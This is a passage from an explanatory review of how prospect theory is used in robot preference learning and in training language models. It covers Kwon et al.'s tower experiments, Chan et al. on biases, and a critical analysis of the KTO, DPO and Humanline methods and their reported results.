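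Most people stopped in every version. When the chance of a red light was 95%, stopping also had the higher expected reward, and the two models fitted about equally well. When the chance was 5%, accelerating had the higher expected reward, and only the prospect-theory model could account for the preference for stopping. This agrees with the usual finding that people overweight small chances of a loss, but they may also have reasons for not running a red light that are unrelated to the ticket.

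The other two studies involved building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority chose the stable tower. The expected-reward model can't reproduce this, because it always gives the option with the higher average at least a 50% chance of being chosen. Kwon and colleagues report that prospect theory fit the choices far better.

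The comparison doesn't show that prospect theory is needed to explain people's choices, because the baseline treated every point as equally valuable and so ruled out ordinary risk aversion. In an expected-utility model with a power utility function, any exponent below 0.97 makes 20 sure points better than a 20% chance of 105, so even slight curvature would have predicted the majority's choice.

The 1992 version of prospect theory with its usual parameters predicts this choice incorrectly. It gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.26, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Kwon and colleagues got a good fit by estimating the parameters from the participants' choices, and they scored each model on the choices used to fit it. A model with several free parameters can easily match one percentage. They also simulated drivers who ranged from cautious to reckless, and the prospect-theory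 model could fit the reckless ones too, which is a sign of low restrictiveness in Fudenberg and colleagues' terms.

The statistical tests are also weaker evidence than they appear. The test reported for the online survey of 50 people has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 samples of model parameters that Kwon and colleagues drew. If the test compares those samples, it doesn't show how much the result would vary with a different group of people.

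In the last study, ten people built towers with the robot in person. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used the expected-reward model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. Participants built the stable tower 75% of the time. The expected-reward robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup they wanted and had to change course. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and felt they had worked more efficiently. Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, although the evidence for that difference is borderline with ten people.

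This is useful evidence that a robot can work better with people when it predicts their choices more accurately. It doesn't favour prospect theory over simpler methods, because a robot programmed to expect caution, or one with a slightly curved utility function, would have reached for the same cups.

### Recovering rewards from simulated users

The robot in the opening example has a harder task than Kwon and colleagues' robot because it must infer from choices how bad a collision is. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulated robot that moved among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. The robot could choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Tung and colleagues ran each action 50 times in each scene because the pedestrians' responses varied. They described each result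 by five features, including collisions, progress towards the goal and distance from pedestrians.

A simulated user then compared pairs of actions. The user had a fixed weight for each feature and followed either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory. Tung and colleagues used two versions of prospect theory, one with the 1992 parameter values and one with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting. Two learning programs used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the weights from the comparisons. One assumed expected utility, while the other assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters along with the weights.

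When users followed prospect theory, the program that assumed it kept improving with more comparisons, and its errors stayed much lower than the expected-utility program's. When users followed expected utility, the expected-utility program did best, since the other program used some of its data to estimate unnecessary parameters. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

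Tung and colleagues measured success by regret in scenes held out of the training data. They define regret as the value of the action the user's own model would choose, minus the value of the action the learned model chooses. The benchmark is therefore the simulated user's own choice, including any loss aversion and probability weighting. A program could learn all five feature weights perfectly and still miss this benchmark if it planned with the true probabilities. For example, the robot's owner would take a 2-second detour to avoid a 1% risk of collision, while a robot that used the true probability would not. Someone who wants to correct for bias would need to know how accurately the program recovered the feature weights, which low regret doesn't show directly.

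The experiment shows that assuming the wrong choice rule can harm reward learning, and that using prospect theory can fix the problem when users follow it. But each program had its best results with simulated users built to match its assumptions. The users with the 1992 parameters were also somewhat more extreme than the original estimates imply, because Tung and colleagues put those parameters into Prelec's formula. That formula gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 0.057, while the 1992 formula gives it 0.040. Tung and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

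### When a bias reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make a person's wants easier to infer if the observer understands the bias. They simulated agents with eight kinds of departure from optimal behaviour, including random noise, short-sightedness and optimism. An observer who knew exactly how each agent made decisions then tried to infer its reward function.

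In one example, an agent can go around a hole to reach a large reward or take a small reward close by. An optimal agent always heads for the large reward, so an observer can't tell from its path whether the small one is worth anything. A short-sighted agent goes for the small reward if it has any value at all, so the observer can infer from its path whether it does.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever its preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. Observing that driver gave about as much information as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

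Chan and colleagues also tested the eight biases in 20 small, randomly generated environments. All but the prospect-theory bias made inference easier at some strength, provided the observer saw enough behaviour. The prospect-theory agent replaced each reward with its logarithm (after adding 1) and multiplied losses by a constant. It then acted optimally for the altered rewards, which may be why its behaviour was no more informative than an optimal agent's.

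That version left out probability weighting. The closest bias in the simulations was an "illusion of control", which either exaggerates or flattens the differences between probabilities. Strong flattening was among the most informative biases, but it would make a 1% chance feel like 39%, which is far more extreme than anything in prospect theory. It is still unclear whether weighting of a realistic strength would help an observer.

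All these advantages depend on having the right model of the bias. When the observer treated a biased agent as optimal apart from logit noise, the results could be worse than making no inference at all. This could happen with the robot's owner. A program that started with every cost between 50 and 400 seconds equally likely, and made no inference, would still assign some probability to costs near the true figure of 100. After hundreds of choices at a 1% risk, a program that assumed expected utility would assign almost all the probability to costs close to 400.

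Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength often did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use published estimates of λ or of the weighting function. But the observer still has to know what type of bias to look for, and real people may have several at once.

One could try to learn the biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents plan, in some cases starting with tasks whose rewards were known. This helped when the alternative was a wrong assumption about the agent, but the network's own inaccuracies outweighed the improvement.

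Chan and colleagues used simulated agents partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether an inferred one is right. An experimenter could partly get around this by setting the rewards. For example, participants could lose a known sum for every collision, and a program without access to that sum would estimate it from their choices. Kwon and colleagues' tower task already has rewards of this kind, but they gave their models the points instead of having the models infer them.

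## Prospect theory in the training of language models

Machine learning researchers had used prospect theory mostly in work on robots until Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to design Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for training language models. In this kind of training, people judge finished answers rather than choose between lotteries, and prospect theory is used only in the formula that turns their judgements into changes to the model.

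### From comparisons to a loss

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and so gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability too. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward function to their choices. They then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

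average reward − β × (divergence of the new model from the old one)

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model produces. Without this penalty, training could, for example, raise the model's score while making its grammar worse.

The procedure is slow and often unstable. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward function. The derivation has three steps:

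1. The model that maximizes the quantity above has a known form. Its probability for an answer is the old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives β × ln(new probability / old probability) + β × ln Z.
3. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference.

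Let g be an answer's log ratio, ln(new probability / old probability). If people preferred A to B, the loss for that pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × [g(A) − g(B)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

A loss here is a measure of how badly the model does on an example, not a loss of money. The model is trained to reduce this measure. The function σ is the logistic curve from the logit rule.

Suppose that the log ratio g is 7 for A and −8 for B. The new model is then about 1,100 times as likely as the old one to produce A. If A is 100 words long, raising the probability of each word by about 7% is enough to do this. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(1.5), or 0.20, down from 0.69 before training, when both log ratios were 0.

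### How KTO scores an answer

KTO uses verdicts on single answers, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down, instead of comparisons. The value of an answer with log ratio g is

- λ⁺ × σ(β × [g − z]) if people approved of it
- λ⁻ × σ(β × [z − g]) if they rejected it

The loss is the answer's λ minus its value. Reducing the loss therefore makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

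The log ratio takes the place of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues call it the implied reward because, by the DPO derivation, a fully trained model's log ratios equal the rewards up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The reference point z is the average log ratio over all the answers the new model might give, the same divergence as in the penalty above. Calculating it exactly would mean generating many answers during training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging the log ratios. If the average is negative, they use 0.

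Take the same two answers, with z = 2, β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1:

- The approved answer has a value of σ(0.1 × [7 − 2]) = σ(0.5) = 0.62, so its loss is 0.38.
- The rejected answer has a value of σ(0.1 × [2 + 8]) = σ(1) = 0.73, so its loss is 0.27.

If both log ratios fall by 12, to −5 and −20, while z stays at 2, the model becomes much less likely to produce the answer people preferred. The DPO loss stays at 0.20 because the gap between the log ratios has not changed, but the combined KTO loss rises from 0.65 to 0.77. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) describes this weakness of pairwise training: a model can reduce its loss while making a good answer less likely, as long as the probability of the bad answer falls by a larger factor.

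### How much of the theory remains

The table compares KTO with the 1992 version of prospect theory.

| Part of the theory | Prospect theory (1992) | KTO with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money won or lost | Log ratio of new to old probability |
| Reference point | Usually what the person has now | Average log ratio of the new model's answers |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Power function, which never levels off | Logistic function, which levels off in both directions |
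| Loss aversion | λ of 2.25, estimated from choices | Two weights, both set to 1 |
| Probability weighting | Inverted S-shape | None |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function because the power function's exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic function is also S-shaped, concave above the reference point and convex below it.

Loss aversion remains only as an adjustable weighting. With equal weights, a small fall in an approved answer's log ratio below the reference point reduces its value by as much as an equal rise above it adds. The weights depend on the answer's label, not on which side of the reference point the answer falls, so an approved answer that the model has made less likely still gets λ⁺, even though it should count as a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a more faithful scheme to future work.

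In practice, the weights mainly make up for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend settings that give approved answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of rejected ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that giving rejected answers more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic answers. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapted the loss to robot control in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They also connected their weights to loss aversion, but set them from the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes λ⁺ and λ⁻ simply as coefficients that weight the two classes.

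Ethayarajh and colleagues left out probability weighting because people who read an answer don't see the model's full range of possible answers. This is reasonable, but it means the raters' labels aren't choices under risk. A risk-seeking rater and a risk-averse rater will give the same labels if they like the same answers. If a rater approves an answer that recommends surgery with a 15% risk of death, the label doesn't show how much weight the rater gave to that risk. KTO isn't designed to estimate anyone's attitude to risk, and it couldn't do so from such data. Developers choose β and the weights by testing which settings produce the best model.

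*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists "prospect theory" as KTO's model of preferences, next to Bradley-Terry for DPO. The parallel is misleading because Bradley-Terry predicts how often people will choose one answer over another, which choice data can refute, while KTO's value function doesn't predict what any rater will do.

### A family that includes DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a broader family of "human-aware losses" as those that score each answer by applying a value function to the answer's log ratio minus a reference point. They prove that DPO belongs to this family. Its reference point is the log ratio of the rejected answer in the pair, and its value function is ln σ, which is concave everywhere. The clipped loss of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, also belongs to the family.

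They compared two methods in the family, DPO and a simplified version of PPO, with two outside it, using models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The methods in the family did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The PPO version matched DPO on all but the largest model, even though its reward was simply +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every other answer.

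Four methods are a small sample for a conclusion about a whole family, as the paper partly concedes. The definition also requires very little psychology. The value function must never fall as the log ratio rises, but it need not have diminishing sensitivity or loss aversion, so even a straight line qualifies.

### The original experiments

The main tests of KTO used two older series of models, Pythia and Llama, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the target answers in the fine-tuning data. After ordinary fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Without fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO produced long, rambling answers in these cases. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

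Most of the data were comparisons between two answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair and made what they call a naive assumption, labelling the preferred answer as approved and the other as rejected, although the losing answer may have been good.

To check that KTO didn't depend on pairs, they discarded up to 90% of the approved answers for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and raised λ⁺ to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. They also trained a Mistral model on only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, and again reported better results than with DPO.

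The difference between KTO and DPO was larger when people judged the answers than when GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred the KTO-trained Mistral model's answer to the reference answer 72.9% of the time, and the DPO-trained model's answer 62.1% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

### What pairwise choices leave open

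One theoretical reason for KTO's success, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, is that a model can predict preferences perfectly without maximizing the value people get from its answers. If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the first 88% of the time. It predicts the same for rewards of −1 and −3. But with a reference point of 0 and β = 1, the logistic value function gives 0.95 and 0.73 for the first pair and 0.27 and 0.05 for the second. Comparing two answers therefore can't show whether people are happy with both or with neither.

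The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when every reward for a prompt shifts by the same amount. If the reference point is the average reward for that prompt, as the definition of the family allows, it shifts with the rewards and the values don't change. The argument also works better for real verdicts on individual answers than for the data in most of the experiments, which came from splitting preference pairs. A rater can approve or reject both answers, but splitting a pair always produces one approval and one rejection, so it adds no information about whether either answer was good.

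KTO can also discard information that comparisons contain. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. With β = 0.1, DPO raises the odds of A over B until they are about 58 times what they were in the old model. If the old model was 100 times as likely to produce B as A, the new one will still usually produce B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, KTO always keeps pushing towards A. This avoids giving people the less popular answer, but unlike DPO, KTO never settles at a point that reflects the 60–40 split, so it loses the information about how much better A is. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

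### Later comparisons

Researchers have since tested KTO alongside other ready-made methods, with mixed results. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) studies how to correct a fact in a model in one language so that the correction carries over to another. KTO scored higher than DPO on every measure, by up to 6 points, but a third method, ORPO, did best overall. The paper attributes DPO's poor result to the lack of a term that directly rewards the model for reproducing the preferred text. KTO has no such term either, so its absence can't fully explain DPO's result.

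All five methods tested in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025), including KTO and DPO, improved emotional-support conversations, and some did better than DPO. The balance of the data can also matter, so *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), which used DPO, ORPO and KTO to classify mental-health text, ran each method with and without rebalanced classes.

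One of the comparisons less favourable to KTO comes from a team that includes Kawin Ethayarajh himself. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KTO and with DPO. On a standard test of following instructions, KTO won 17.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and DPO won 18.1%, after adjusting for answer length. When the model trained on its own newly generated answers, KTO won 22.5% and DPO won 25.0%. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a general advantage for KTO.

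Ethayarajh and colleagues predicted roughly this in 2024. They argued that no loss function is best in every setting, and they expected DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain few errors.

### Humanline and perceived probability

Liu and colleagues wanted to restore the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. They start from the observation that online training, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced, usually works better than offline training on a fixed collection of answers from other sources. But online training is slower, because people or software must score new answers during training.

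In their explanation, people judge a model by what they expect it to produce, and they overweight its extreme answers as they do extreme prizes. Training should therefore use answers in the proportions people perceive. A model's own fresh answers come closer to those proportions than answers from a better or worse model do, which would explain why online training works better.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the training answers are close enough to the perceived proportions, the resulting error in utility is small. They did not measure anyone's perceptions, because doing so over so many possible answers is intractable. Instead, they assume that the 1992 weighting curve for money also holds for text.

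Their method, humanline sampling, compares the new and old models' probabilities for each word in an answer. If the ratio falls below a random threshold, the word stays in the answer but doesn't affect training. The distribution of the threshold depends on γ, the parameter that bends the weighting curve. To derive this rule, Liu and colleagues assume that any particular long answer has a probability p so small that its weight is about p^γ. With γ = 0.61, a one-in-a-million answer would be weighted as if its probability were about one in 4,600. This simplification treats every answer as the most extreme one, which removes the 1992 theory's dependence on rank.

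For most experiments they used a simpler version with two changes to the usual training:

- **Clipping:** the program limits the ratio of new to old probability for each word to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. Words outside this range have no influence.
- **Syncing:** every few steps, the program replaces the old model with a recent copy of the new one, so the standard of comparison moves as the model improves.

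PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular online method, already include a form of clipping. Liu and colleagues prove that this clipping is a special case of humanline sampling, and conclude that these methods work partly because they reproduce a human bias. The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the derivation from prospect theory, the random threshold has two parameters, one equal to γ, which is at most 1, and the other equal to 1. Ordinary clipping appears only when both parameters grow without bound, so the first can no longer equal γ. Liu and colleagues also chose the clipping limits of 0.22 and 4.48 because they worked best, not because of an estimate of γ.

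The practical results are better than the theory behind them. The table shows how often the Llama 3 model won against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline changes | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

With these changes, offline training matched online training for all three losses, and for GRPO it took less than a sixth of the time. In a separate test on mathematics problems, a small model trained with humanline GRPO still reached 59% accuracy when new answers were collected 1/64 as often.

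Some of these results depend heavily on the adjustment for length. Without it, the changes raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while online KTO reached 19.5%. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with humanline DPO matched online training on the adjusted win rate, but its unadjusted win rate was 61%, compared with 74% for online training. The same model did worse when trained on a weaker model's answers, with an adjusted win rate of 56%, well below the 66% from online training. Liu and colleagues stress that their method does not work with all offline data.

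They also tested the two changes separately. With clipping alone, offline training did as badly as with neither change. With syncing alone, it did better but still fell short of online training, and adding clipping closed the gap. Syncing therefore accounts for most of the gain, but it moves the reference point and has nothing to do with how people perceive probabilities. Probability weighting could explain only the smaller part of the improvement, which came from adding clipping. Even that part may have another explanation, since clipping is a common way to stabilize training.

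### Psychology or the shape of the loss

The same question applies to KTO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues again changed one part at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons, and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Version | Mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
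| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| No reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Concave value function | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| Straight-line value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Rejected answers count double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Approved answers count double | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |

The S-shape of the value function mattered most. Making the function concave everywhere, as in DPO, removed nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO on these two tests. The reference point helped a little. But counting rejected answers double, the setting closest to measured human loss aversion, made the model much worse at mixed reasoning. If KTO worked because it matched human psychology, this version should have been among the best. Standard KTO also did worse than DPO on a test of answering questions in several languages, scoring 31.2 to DPO's 36.5.

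Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a simpler explanation for the S-shape, which is that it limits the damage from wrong labels. Suppose that a rater approved a bad answer by mistake, and that the answer's log ratio is 30 below the reference point. With β = 0.1, a KTO update pushes the model towards this answer less than a fifth as hard as towards an answer at the reference point. With the concave function, the update pushes nearly twice as hard as at the reference point. An engineer who had never heard of prospect theory might choose an S-shaped loss for this reason alone. The collapse with a straight line can also be explained without prospect theory, since the model can then keep reducing its loss indefinitely by making rejected answers less likely.

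The data also fit this explanation better. KTO's largest reported advantage over DPO, 13.5 percentage points in mathematics, comes from an experiment that didn't involve any person's feelings about gains and losses. An AI system supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback, and both tests in the table only check whether answers are correct. The same objection applies to Humanline's mathematics result. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because the model reasons in human language, but they don't test this.

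Results with images are closer to a test of human taste. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) adapted KTO to an image-generating model, and people preferred its images to those of a DPO-trained model 69% of the time. The paper also compared value functions in a small experiment with artificial points on a plane. A concave function pushed the model so far from the undesirable points that it also missed the desirable ones, a convex function let through too many undesirable points, and the S-shaped function balanced the two effects. No humans rated the points, so this is again evidence about the shape of the loss. Li and colleagues consider the choice of value function an open question.

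Other researchers have modified the loss without drawing on psychology. Afanasyev and Iov added one term that keeps preferred answers likely and another that stops the words of rejected answers from becoming too improbable. They report better results than with DPO on three small models, but they did not test KTO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". Researchers could test whether the psychology contributes anything by measuring how strongly individual raters react to better and worse answers, then training a model for each rater with a matching value function. If raters liked their own models no more than models trained with someone else's function, KTO's advantage would come from the shape of the loss alone. Researchers could also remove errors from the labels.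 KTO's advantage should then shrink if it came from resistance to those errors, but remain if it came from matching human values.
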